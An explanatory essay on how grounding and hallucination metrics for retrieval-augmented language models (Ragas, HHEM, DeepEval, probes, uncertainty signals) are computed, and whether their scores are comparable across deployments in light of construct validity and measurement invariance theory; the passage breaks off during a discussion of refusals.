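# Whether grounding and hallucination metrics measure the same thing across deployments

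## What do grounding and hallucination metrics compute?

Large language models usually write fluent text, but some of it is false or goes beyond the documents they were given. Researchers call such passages hallucinations, though they disagree about what the word covers. Grounding and hallucination metrics are programs that estimate how much hallucination an answer contains. Each takes an answer, usually with the text the model worked from, and returns a score or a label.

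Groundedness, which some tools call faithfulness, is the degree to which the text given to a model supports its answer. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that a stated metric or a human labeller marks as containing a hallucination. Companies compute both for each deployment, meaning one use of a model in production with its own users, subject domain, documents, prompt and model version. The scored model writes the answers, and the judge, which is a language model or trained classifier, evaluates them.

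### From question to answer

Most of these metrics are used for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents before the model answers. For example, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a small system of this kind and published its settings in *ragR*. One of their test collections was a single textbook, *Gray's Anatomy for Students*. The software cut the book into chunks of 1,600 characters, each overlapping its neighbour by 480 so that fewer ideas were split at a boundary. An embedding model then turned each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The stored chunks are called the retrieval corpus.

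When a question came in, the system embedded it the same way, found the five closest chunks and pasted them into a prompt next to the question. Those five chunks are the context. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then wrote the answer. The context was all the model could see of the book, but it could also use what it had learned in training, and an answer can mix the two without showing which part came from which. The search returns the five nearest chunks even when none of them is relevant, so the model has to decide when to decline to answer. Rehman and colleagues instructed it to reply that it did not know in such cases.

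### From answer to score

Scoring happens afterwards. A widely copied recipe comes from Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, the paper behind a software library of the same name. They wanted a metric that works without reference answers, because people building a retrieval system usually have none. The inputs are the question, the context and the answer. A language model acting as judge first rewrites the answer as a list of short statements. A second prompt asks it whether the context supports each statement, with a brief explanation before each yes or no. The faithfulness score is then

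F = |V| / |S|

where S is the set of statements and V is the set of those that the judge marked as supported. The library's current documentation page, Ragas' *Faithfulness*, works through a case. The context describes Einstein as German-born and gives his birth date as 14 March 1879, while the answer has him born in Germany on 20 March. That makes two statements. The context supports the country and not the date, so the score is 0.5.

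To check the metric, Es and colleagues had ChatGPT answer a question about each of 50 Wikipedia pages twice, once with the page's introduction and once without. Human annotators picked the more faithful answer, and the Ragas score matched their choice 95% of the time, compared with 72% when ChatGPT was asked to rate the answers from 0 to 10. This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy, because telling which answer was written from the page is easier than finding one unsupported claim in an otherwise sound paragraph.

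Every step of the calculation involves a choice that can change the score, including how to split an answer into statements. In the ragR tests, 30 answers about *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* produced 77 statements, and 30 answers about a UNESCO policy brief produced 175. For answers of average length, one unsupported statement therefore lowers the score by about 0.39 for *Alice* and about 0.17 for the policy brief. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, concludes that claim-level results from different splitting policies are not interchangeable, even when the checking step is similar. Refusals raise another choice, because an answer of "I don't know" contains no factual statements and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Rehman and colleagues kept out-of-scope questions out of their study partly for this reason. A production system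 can't do that, so someone has to decide whether a refusal scores 1, scores 0 or is left out of the average.

The checking step varies too. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) re-implements Ragas faithfulness but compares each statement with the retrieved documents one at a time, because the judge can take in only a limited amount of text. A claim that needs two documents to support it could pass in the original version and fail in this one, even though both versions have the same name.

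The metric then has to combine the results for individual claims into one overall result. A plain fraction gives every supported claim equal weight, which *GSAR* (2026) criticises because a claim backed by a tool-verified value counts for no more than one backed by general domain knowledge. Other tools don't use a fraction. For example, the method in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) combines the claim labels into a single verdict on the whole answer.

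The last step is a threshold, which turns a score into a pass or a fail. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies it to single claims and keeps a claim if its estimated probability of support is at least 0.50. The testing library DeepEval applies it to the answer's overall score. The default is also 0.5, according to DeepEval's *Faithfulness* page, so an answer can pass with half of its claims failing. A strict mode instead gives a perfect answer 1 and any other answer 0.

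### Supported, contradicted or not mentioned

Factuality, unlike groundedness, is about whether an answer is true of the world, regardless of the text the model was working from. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, gives an example on the model card for its classifier HHEM (*hallucination evaluation model*). The context states that the capital of France is Berlin, so an answer of "Berlin" would be grounded but false. The answer in the example is "Paris", which is true but ungrounded, and the open version of HHEM scores it 0.011 on a scale where 1 means full support.

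Operators often want a metric to penalise a true answer when the supplied documents don't support it. If a shop's documents give a 30-day refund period, the assistant should go by those documents and not by what shops generally do. DataRobot, which publishes a grounding benchmark for AI agents, deliberately scores a correct answer as a hallucination when the supplied passage doesn't contain it.

A claim can also be ungrounded in two different ways. Belikova and Rykov formally classify a proposition as supported, contradicted or undetermined relative to a given body of evidence. The wrong birthday for Einstein is contradicted. The context neither supports nor contradicts an undetermined claim, which may well be true.

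HHEM's scale runs from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support), so a claim should score lower if the source doesn't address it. The model card pairs "I am in California" with "I am in United States". With California as the context, the broader claim scores 0.65. When the two are swapped, the score falls to 0.13, because being in the United States doesn't settle which state. The first version of HHEM didn't always score unsupported claims low. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* announcement shows a passage about the film *Boyhood* that never names its director, and a summary that does. The first version gave the summary 0.98, and version 2.1 gave it 0.26.

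DeepEval's faithfulness metric has the same name as the one in Ragas and almost the same formula, but it tests claims differently. By default, a claim counts as truthful if it does not contradict the context, so a claim the context doesn't address should pass. The FAQ on the same page contradicts this, describing a real-world truth missing from the retrieved text as unfaithful, so users may want to try an example before relying on either description. One option stops ambiguous claims from counting as faithful. In an alternative mode, a separate judging model called Jev answers three questions about the whole answer, covering support, contradiction and overall grounding, instead of splitting it into claims. The score in that mode is a weighted mean, with the support question counting double.

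### The families of metric

Claim-by-claim scoring is one approach among several. They differ first of all in what they take in and what they give back.

| Family | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Word or embedding overlap | Answer, plus a reference answer or the context | Similarity score |
| Question-answering check | Answer and context | Share of questions on which the two agree |
| Entailment classifier | Context and answer | Score from 0 to 1 |
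| Claim-by-claim scoring | Question, context and answer | Share of claims that pass |
| Language-model judge | Context, answer and grading instructions | A grade on whatever scale the prompt sets |
| Uncertainty signal | Repeated answers or word probabilities from the scored model | Degree of doubt |
| Internal-state probe | Activations inside a model as it processes text | Probability of hallucination |

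The oldest of these metrics measure word overlap. ROUGE, for example, counts the word sequences that two texts share. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) explains that overlap is a poor measure of faithfulness because it misses synonyms and gives connective words the same weight as the words that carry the facts. A sentence that gets Einstein's birthday wrong by six days still matches nearly every word of the correct one. Embedding metrics such as BERTScore handle synonyms better, but they can score two sentences on the same subject as similar even when they state different facts. Metrics also differ in which text they compare the answer with. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses ROUGE-L to measure overlap with a reference answer and Knowledge-F1 to measure overlap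 with the source text, so only Knowledge-F1 is relevant to groundedness.

Question-answering checks, such as QAGS and Q², came next. They generate questions from the answer, try to answer them from the source, and compare the replies with what the answer says. This requires one model to write the questions and another to answer them, so a badly worded question or a wrong reply can lower the score even when the original answer is faithful. Overlap metrics and question-answering checks still appear in research comparisons, mostly as baselines.

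Entailment classifiers, which learn from labelled pairs of texts to estimate whether one follows from the other, are still in use. HHEM-2.1-Open, the free version of Vectara's classifier, is built on T5, a small Google language model. It takes the context and the answer as a pair and produces a "hallucinated" value and a "consistent" value, the second of which is the score. It scores the answer as a whole unless the user splits it into claims. Ragas offers that option, with HHEM replacing the language model in the claim-checking step. The model needs under 600 MB of memory and takes about a second and a half to process 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on an ordinary modern processor. Vectara's paid version was HHEM-2.3 when the company published its *Hallucination Detection* comparison, which treats a score of 0.5 or below as a hallucination.

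Language-model judges are more flexible. The evaluator gives a model the context, the answer and instructions, and asks for a grade. Malin and colleagues found that such judges commonly correlate best with human opinion, which helps explain why so many tools use them. Grading scales vary. DataRobot's judge returns 1 or 0, while the evaluator from Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, uses five levels from "Not At All" to "Completely Yes" and checks the answer against the conversation history. Ragas scoring also uses a language-model judge, with extra structure, and Databricks offers it as a ready-made scorer that lets the customer pick the judge model. Judge models also differ across tools and over time. The 2023 Ragas paper used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and DeepEval now defaults to GPT-5.4.

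Uncertainty signals work on a different principle: a model that is making something up will tend to make up something different each time. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of 16 detectors, sort the methods by how much access they need to the scored model. SelfCheckGPT needs only text. It samples several answers to one question and checks whether they contradict the main answer. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. If p is the share of the probability in each group, then

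H = −Σ p log p

Ten samples that all mean the same thing give an entropy of 0. An even split between two meanings gives about 0.69, using natural logarithms. Sampling takes five to ten times as much compute as generating one answer, according to figures cited in *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026).

These signals are useful when there is no trusted text to check against, which is the case Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) study in *From Tokens to Semantics*. They note that semantic entropy becomes uninformative when all the samples fall into one group, and that word probabilities can miss errors the model makes with consistent confidence. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025) traces some of those errors to falsehoods in the training data. A more basic problem for measuring groundedness is that none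 of these calculations compares the answer with the context, so a model that confidently adds facts from memory will score well.

Internal-state probes use a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Older probes needed activations from the model being scored, so they couldn't score models available only through a company's interface. Rathmayr and colleagues instead use a second model, the observer, which processes the context, question and finished answer without generating anything. They average its middle-layer activations over the words of the answer and feed the result to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability. They trained the classifier on 15,090 human-labelled responses from the RAGTruth dataset and tested it on another 2,700.

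The reported measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated response gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes reached between 0.879 and 0.894, depending on the observer model. LettuceDetect, a classifier that marks unsupported stretches of text, reached 0.864, and averaging its score with the best probe's gave 0.924. An entailment model called MiniCheck got 0.663. When asked whether the answer contained anything unsupported, the four observer models got between 0.418 and 0.728. However, the probes and LettuceDetect had trained on examples from the same dataset, and the prompted judges were small models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, so a frontier model might do much better as a judge.

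### One answer under four rules

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of rule. A tenant in Britain asks a housing association's assistant about boiler servicing. The retrieved context accurately states that the association services each gas boiler once a year, the visit takes about an hour, and tenants pay nothing. The assistant repeats all three points and adds that the engineer must be on the Gas Safe Register, which British law requires but the context doesn't mention.

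The answer contains four claims, and three of them are supported. Suppose the deployment produces 100 such answers and every judge makes no mistakes.

| Rule | One answer | 100 such answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims the context supports | 0.75 | Mean score of 0.75 |
| Strict: any unsupported claim makes the answer a hallucination | Hallucinated | Hallucination rate of 100% |
| Contradiction-only: silence in the context is acceptable | Clean | Hallucination rate of 0% |
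| Factuality: is each claim true of the world? | 4 out of 4 | All claims true |

So even a perfectly accurate judge can report a hallucination rate of either 100% or 0% for the same 100 answers, because the two rates count different things. Whether the remark about the register is a fault depends on whether the association welcomes true and useful additions or wants its assistant to say only what the association's own documents support.

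The choice of threshold also changes the result. All 100 answers pass if the required claim-level score is 0.7, and all 100 fail if it is 0.8. Averages also hide how the failures are spread. A second deployment where 75 answers have full support and 25 have none would also have a mean score of 0.75, but its hallucination rate under the strict rule would be 25%. Those 25 answers are probably much worse for the people who receive them than a true but unsupported remark about gas engineers.

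### Why organisations compare the numbers

Retrieval systems need a lot of tuning because, as Es and colleagues point out, their performance depends on the retrieval model, the corpus, the language model and the wording of the prompt, among other things. A team changes one of these, scores a batch of answers again and checks whether the score rose. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so an automatic score is often the only one available in time.

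The comparisons then spread beyond the team. Buyers want to know which model to license, and Vectara reports that many organisations rely on its public hallucination leaderboard when choosing. A company with several assistants wants to know which one needs attention first, or whether a new model version is safe to release. Some want a figure to show outsiders, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists HHEM as a clear, trackable score that supports disclosures to stakeholders about a model's reliability. A number between 0 and 1 suits all these uses because it fits in a dashboard column whatever the product. The housing assistant's 0.75 can appear above a legal search tool's 0.82, even if only one of the metrics penalises claims that the source doesn't mention.

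## When do two scores measure the same thing?

A manager who sees 0.75 for the housing assistant and 0.82 for the legal search tool will probably conclude that the legal tool is better grounded. That conclusion assumes that both numbers reflect groundedness and that they reflect it in the same way. Psychologists have long had this problem with tests of intelligence, attitudes and personality, and they treat the two assumptions separately. Construct validity is the extent to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of a construct, a property that can't be observed directly. Measurement invariance is the condition that cases equal on the construct have the same distribution of scores in every group. Good evidence can support a metric in one deployment even if its scores there aren't comparable with its scores in another.

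### Evidence that a score measures its construct

The term "construct validity" came from an American Psychological Association committee that worked in the early 1950s on what test publishers should investigate before releasing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the classic account, describing a construct as an attribute that testers postulate and assume to show up in test performance. Construct validity matters when no single measure fully defines the quality being tested. This is partly true of groundedness, because human labels exist but depend on the labelling rule and the labeller.

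To provide content evidence, a tester defines a universe of possible tasks and shows that the test items are a systematic sample of it. For a grounding metric, the sample has to cover the kinds of error as well as the topics. If a vendor has checked a metric only on answers with wrong dates and figures, there is little evidence that it will work for an assistant that mostly goes wrong by adding advice that the documents don't contain.

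Criterion evidence comes from comparing the score with a criterion, an independent measure of whatever the tester cares about. Cronbach and Meehl called this concurrent validity when the tester takes both measures at about the same time, and predictive validity when the criterion is measured later. Es and colleagues reported that Ragas matched human choices 95% of the time, which is concurrent evidence. A finding that deployments with low scores later receive more complaints about wrong answers would be predictive evidence.

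The criterion can itself be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl used the thermometer to show how a test can become better than the criterion that first justified it. People had reason to take mercury thermometers seriously because the readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt. The readings then proved more regular than touch (samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading), physicists explained why, and people stopped treating touch as the standard. An automated check might likewise become more accurate than a tired person labelling answers about a long contract. But people had several kinds of evidence for trusting thermometers over touch, so a vendor can't dismiss disagreements with human labels just by saying the humans were mistaken.

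Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same thing, and discriminant evidence is a lack of strong agreement between measures of different things. Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a new measure needs both, because every score depends on the method of measurement as well as the trait. They proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

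One of their examples uses 1934 data on schoolchildren. Pupils rated one another on courtesy, honesty and other traits, and a word-association test provided a second measure of each trait. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. The peer ratings seem to have mostly measured whether a classmate made a good impression. A language-model judge that grades answers for both groundedness and clarity could easily produce the same pattern. If its groundedness grades correlate more strongly with its clarity grades than with human labels of groundedness, the groundedness score largely measures good writing.

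Agreement is also stronger evidence that two scores measure the same thing when the methods behind them differ. Campbell and Fiske described reliability as agreement between maximally similar methods and validity as agreement between maximally different ones, with a continuum in between. Agreement between two judge models from the same developer, given nearly the same prompt, is close to the reliability end, and the models could agree on every answer while making all the same mistakes.

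Two grounding metrics might rank ten models in the same order only because both reflect the models' general quality. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes two earlier studies in which the average correlation between benchmark scores was 0.56 (29 models) and 0.73 (591 models). Agreement on individual answers from a single model would be better evidence that both metrics measure groundedness.

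Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, later argued in *Validity* (1987) that construct validity is the only type of validity and that it calls for several lines of evidence. His 1989 chapter in the handbook *Educational Measurement*, as quoted on a slide from NAGB, the board that oversees national school tests in the United States, defines validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on scores. On this view, a metric's validity depends on how people interpret and use its scores. The same metric could be good enough for picking out answers that a person should check but useless for ranking two products.

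AI researchers often skip this work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks from six leading conferences, selected from 46,114 by keyword search, GPT-4o mini screening and a team of 29 expert reviewers. Of the 445, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, though the reviewers judged almost half of the definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

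These percentages are approximate. When two people reviewed the same article, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The figure for statistical tests is probably the most reliable, because it's easier to see whether an article has error bars than to decide whether a definition is contested. The review sampled research benchmarks published up to 2024, most of which test abilities such as reasoning and coding. It didn't include the grounding metrics that companies run on live products, though I would be surprised if those did much better.

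### The definition of measurement invariance

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two main threats to validity. A test can leave out part of the construct, as a grounding metric does if it catches contradictions but ignores claims that the context doesn't mention. A test can also measure things unrelated to the construct. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge with long questions that are hard to read, so poor readers score too low for what they know. If one group contains more poor readers than another, the difference between the group averages is partly a difference in reading ability.

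Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gave the standard formal condition for ruling this out. In the notation now common, it is

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X is the observed score, ξ (xi) is the true level of the construct, and g is the group the case belongs to. F is the distribution function, which gives the probability that the score is at or below any chosen value, and the vertical bar means "given". So the left side is the distribution of scores among cases with a certain true level in a certain group, and the right side is the distribution among all cases with that true level. If the two are always equal, once you know how grounded an answer really is, knowing which deployment it came from doesn't help you predict its score.

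Invariance requires equally grounded answers to receive the same score, whichever deployment they come from. Average scores can still differ widely between deployments if one is much better grounded than another.

Invariance also holds only for a particular way of dividing up the cases. Meredith pointed out that a test could be invariant between men and women but no longer be invariant once the tester splits each sex by age. Similarly, a metric might behave identically in two products overall but score English and Welsh answers differently within each.

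Meredith's own data, the scores of 86 women and 71 men aged about 53 on 12 cognitive tests, provide an example of failure. A model with three underlying abilities fitted satisfactorily only if it allowed men and women to have different averages on some tests, beyond any differences the abilities explained. One was a test of general information, and Meredith attributed the gap to the men having had more education. A man and a woman with equal underlying abilities would therefore have different expected scores on that test. Meredith argued that this kind of bias probably comes from other hidden variables that the test's makers did not intend to measure. For a grounding metric, these variables might include sentence length, technical vocabulary and the number of claims in an answer.

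### Levels of invariance

Researchers usually check invariance with a factor model, which treats each item on a test as a noisy reflection of the construct:

x = τ + λξ + ε

Here x is the score on one item. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected score when ξ is zero, and the loading λ (lambda) is how much the expected score rises when ξ rises by one unit. The last term, ε (epsilon), is noise. Each item has its own τ and λ, and the question is whether they are the same in every group.

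In an invented example, a judge grades answers from 0 to 10, and true groundedness runs from 0 to 1. In the first deployment, τ is 2 and λ is 6, so half-grounded answers get 5 on average and fully grounded ones get 8.

Suppose a second deployment has a τ of 5 and a λ of 3. Fully grounded answers still get 8, but half-grounded ones get 6.5. Improving from half to full groundedness adds 3 points in the first deployment and 1.5 in the second, so the second team appears to have achieved half as much.

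If a deployment instead has the same loading of 6 but an intercept of 1, improvements raise the score by the same amount as in the first deployment, but every answer scores one point lower. One point out of ten is 0.1, which is more than the gap between 0.75 and 0.82.

The noise can also differ between deployments. Suppose that τ and λ match those of the first deployment, the errors follow a bell curve, and any answer graded below 7 goes to a human reviewer. About 16% of fully grounded answers go to review if the errors have a standard deviation of 1, and about 31% do if it is 2, even though the average grade is 8 in both cases.

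Psychologists arrange these conditions in four levels, each of which includes the ones above it in the table.

| Level | What has to match across groups | What one can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which construct | Whether the construct has the same structure, but no amounts |
| Metric | Loadings (λ) | Sizes of differences within each group, and links between the construct and other things |
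| Scalar | Intercepts (τ) | Group averages |
| Strict | Variance of the noise (ε) | Individual raw scores, and the share of cases beyond a cut-off |

To test a level, the researcher fits the model with the relevant values free to differ between groups, fits it again with those values held equal, and measures how much worse the second version fits the data. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is close to 1 for a good model. Kearns gives 0.90 as the conventional minimum for an acceptable model and 0.95 for an excellent one. By the usual rule of thumb, a level fails if the CFI drops by more than 0.01 between the two versions. Many researchers also check the RMSEA, an error index that is lower for better models, and treat a rise of 0.015 or more as a failure.

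*Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026), for example, reanalysed a survey of trust in scientists in which 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions answered a 12-question scale. The CFI was 0.956 at the configural level and 0.950 at the metric level, a drop small enough to accept. At the scalar level it fell by another 0.029, to 0.921. By the usual rule, the survey supports comparing how trust relates to other attitudes in different countries, but not ranking countries by their average trust.

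The practical effect of this mismatch is less clear. Yang and Ma applied a statistical adjustment for it, and 62 of the 68 places changed rank. However, the adjustment worked for only two of the scale's four dimensions, and dropping the other two caused most of the movement. When they compared adjusted and unadjusted scores on just the two remaining dimensions, 36 places changed rank, by a median of one position.

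Psychologists disagree about how strictly to require invariance. Yang and Ma describe one camp that considers worry about invariance overstated and accepts some comparisons under imperfect equivalence. The other camp holds that a failure of invariance can distort averages, rankings and correlations in ways that look just like real differences. Wu, Li and Zumbo treat strict invariance as necessary for comparing a construct across groups. A company could reasonably ask whether the likely distortion is as large as the gap it wants to act on. A small shift in intercept won't reverse a gap between 0.40 and 0.82, but it could easily reverse one between 0.75 and 0.82.

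### From test-takers to AI answers

To apply this theory to grounding metrics, we have to decide what takes the place of the person taking the test. The most natural mapping follows.

| Testing people | Scoring AI answers |
|---|---|
| Person | One answer, together with its question and context |
| Item | One check that the evaluator applies to every answer |
| Rater | The judge |
| Group | The deployment |

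The row for items is the weakest. On an ordinary test, everyone answers the same questions, so the tester can compare loadings between groups. The claims in an AI answer are a poor substitute for those questions because they differ from one answer to the next. A fixed set of checks works better. For instance, DeepEval's alternative mode applies the same three questions to every answer. An evaluator could also run several metrics on each answer and treat each metric as an item, though metrics that share a judge model will also share its errors. A dashboard that stores only one score per answer doesn't have enough information for a factor analysis.

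The factor model also assumes a direction of cause that doesn't always fit. In this model, the construct produces the item scores, as an outgoing temperament is supposed to produce outgoing answers on a questionnaire. Measurement theorists call this a reflective model. In a formative model, the items make up the construct. The share of supported claims is formative, because an answer's groundedness consists of whether each of its claims is supported, and no underlying cause makes them all supported or unsupported together. The reflective model makes more sense when the items are separate metrics applied to the same answer, because the answer itself influences all of their scores.

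The population is also harder to define for deployments than for people. Psychologists calibrate a test on a sample from a defined group, such as English-speaking adults. A deployment's answers come from one model under one prompt, so the whole population changes when a developer edits either. Defining the population is even harder if the unit is the model rather than the answer. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, that the set of available models changes quickly, and that size affects so many scores that a supposed ability can be a proxy for size.

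*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, argues against taking measurement invariance between language models for granted. One of its examples is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on legal questions would raise a model's average considerably, but it would be strange to call the model more intelligent in general. Since developers train their models on different data and to different degrees, the same average can reflect different things in different models.

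Sühr and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times and compared the results with published figures for 470 people. One item asks whether the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in the human sample and 0.25 in GPT-4's answers, so the trait accounted for about 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% of the variation in the model's. They used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and treated repeated runs of one model as a population, which they call disputable. The results are decent evidence that this questionnaire doesn't measure the same thing in that model as in people. The experiment doesn't compare one language model with another, so the claim about models rests on the argument about training.

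That argument applies only partly to grounding metrics. It is doubtful whether a language model has a personality at all, but once someone has fixed the rule, an answer clearly either goes beyond its context or doesn't, and a person with the documents and enough time can check. Groundedness is therefore a real property of answers, but a judge might still score one model's answers more leniently than another's because of how they are phrased.

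Sühr and colleagues concede that benchmarks can rank models well. When researchers rebuilt the test sets for two well-known image-recognition benchmarks, accuracy changed but the order of the models stayed the same. According to the position paper, though, such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and a company choosing between commercial models can't assume they were.

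### Hallucination rates as yes/no flags

The definition is simpler to apply to hallucinations because human checkers can usually decide whether an answer contains one. Many dashboards show a hallucination rate, which is the share of answers that a metric flags. Let ξ be 1 if the answer contains a hallucination under the stated rule and 0 if it doesn't, and let X be 1 if the metric flags the answer and 0 otherwise. Because X has only two possible values, its distribution depends only on the probability of a flag.

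Two probabilities therefore describe the metric's behaviour in any deployment. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly hallucinated answers that the metric flags. Specificity (Sp) is the share of truly grounded answers that it leaves unflagged, so 1 − Sp is the rate of false alarms among grounded answers. For a yes/no flag, measurement invariance means only that every deployment has the same Se (Meredith's condition at ξ = 1) and the same Sp (the condition at ξ = 0).

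The rate on the dashboard depends on one more quantity, the prevalence π, which is the true share of hallucinated answers in the deployment. Every flag is either a hallucination that the metric caught or a false alarm. Hallucinated answers make up a share π of the total and the metric flags Se of them, which contributes Se·π. Grounded answers make up the remaining 1 − π, and the metric wrongly flags 1 − Sp of those. Adding the two gives the flagged rate:

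p = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)

Take three invented deployments, each producing 10,000 answers.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (π) | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (Se) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Specificity (Sp) | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Hallucinations caught | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Hallucinations missed | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| False alarms | 190 | 950 | 90 |
| Flagged rate (p) | 5.9% | 13.5% | 4.9% |

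C has twice as many hallucinated answers as A or B, but it has the lowest rate on the dashboard and would be the only one to pass a rule that blocked releases above 5%. A and B have the same share of hallucinated answers, but B's displayed rate is more than twice A's. The metric catches 400 hallucinations in each deployment, so the differences between the displayed rates come entirely from false alarms.

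Rearranging the formula shows how this connects with the factor model:

p = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)π

This is a straight line in π. Its intercept is the false-alarm rate 1 − Sp, which corresponds to τ, and its slope is Se + Sp − 1, which corresponds to the loading λ. The slope is 0.78 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.39 for C. If each team removed the hallucinations from two answers in every hundred, the displayed rate would fall by about 1.6 percentage points in A, 1.4 in B and 0.8 in C. C's team would seem to have done half as well as A's for the same real improvement. Within a single deployment, the displayed rate still moves in the same direction as π, as long as Se and Sp stay fixed and add up to more than 1.

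An invariant metric can still produce different flag rates in two deployments. If A's metric kept its sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.98 in a deployment with a prevalence of 10%, it would flag 9.8% of answers there, against 5.9% in A, because hallucinations are more common there. Matching rates don't establish invariance either. A deployment with a prevalence of 10%, a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.99 would have the same 5.9% flag rate as A, despite having twice the prevalence.

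The flagged rate is one known number that depends on three unknown ones, so a dashboard alone can't separate them. A company needs human labels from each deployment to estimate Se and Sp before it can test whether they match or correct for the difference. It also needs enough answers, because in a sample of 200, chance alone could easily move A's displayed rate by three percentage points in either direction, which is more than the gap between A and C.

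Sensitivity can also change when the mix of errors changes, even if the metric's detection rate for each kind of error stays the same. Suppose that in every deployment a metric catches 90% of contradictions and 40% of claims that the context doesn't mention. If 80% of a deployment's hallucinations are contradictions and the rest are unmentioned claims, the metric's overall sensitivity is 0.80, the same as in A. If they are all unmentioned claims, it is 0.40, the same as in C. The metric is invariant for each kind of error, but not when a dashboard combines them as "hallucination". Reporting the kinds separately would fix this problem, provided labellers can agree on which kind each error is.

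## Do the metrics agree on what a hallucination is?

Reporting contradictions and unmentioned claims separately only works if people agree on what to count, and researchers don't even agree on what "hallucination" means. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sorted 91 papers by how they define the term. All 91 dealt with text, had the word in their title and appeared at one of five major machine learning or language conferences between 2021 and 2025.

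| Definition of hallucination | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any factually incorrect output, however confident | 36 | 40% |
| Confident, factually incorrect output | 32 | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to the supplied text | 19 | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4 | 4% |

Only about a fifth of the papers define hallucination as a failure of groundedness, while 68 define it as some kind of factual error. A vendor who cites this literature to support a grounding metric will therefore often be citing work on factuality. The categories are rough because each paper is assigned to only one. For instance, a paper on reducing both factuality and faithfulness errors counts under factual error. Groundedness would probably still be in the minority under a more generous count.

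### Choosing what counts

Much of the disagreement is about the reference, the source used to judge whether a claim is right. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it conflicts with the passage, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might call it correct. In retrieval systems, an evaluator could check the answer against the passages the model received or against the whole retrieval corpus. A true claim from a page the search missed would fail against the passages but pass against the corpus.

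Evaluators also have to decide how to classify true claims that the reference doesn't contain, such as the housing assistant's remark about the Gas Safe Register. DataRobot counts them as hallucinations. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of human-labelled summaries, calls an unsupported claim "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logic backs it up and a reader would find it acceptable or welcome.

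Reasonable inferences are harder to classify. Suppose a pharmacy's web page gives its hours as 9 to 5, Monday to Friday, and an assistant tells a customer that the shop is closed on Saturdays. The page doesn't mention Saturdays, so a strict checker would mark the claim as unsupported, but most people would draw the same conclusion. If the assistant says the shop is open for eight hours a day, almost everyone would accept the arithmetic. There is no obvious cutoff between the two inferences, and a judge model will apply one even if its prompt doesn't mention inference.

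Some tasks also invite invention. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 79 language models creative tasks, such as writing a story from a sheet of facts or improvising a repair with limited tools. Two annotators judged the results and accepted roughly a fifth of the unsupported content as something the prompt allowed. That share ranged only from 18.7% to 22.8% across ten types of hallucination. A metric that penalises every unsupported claim would count this accepted content as error.

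### Refusals and hedged answers

Kim and colleagues argue that hallucination should mean only confident error, because a confident wrong answer gives the reader no reason to check it. A model that replies "I don't know" has failed to answer but hasn't misled anyone. In their small survey of 24 researchers who had been first author on a hallucination paper, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did so.

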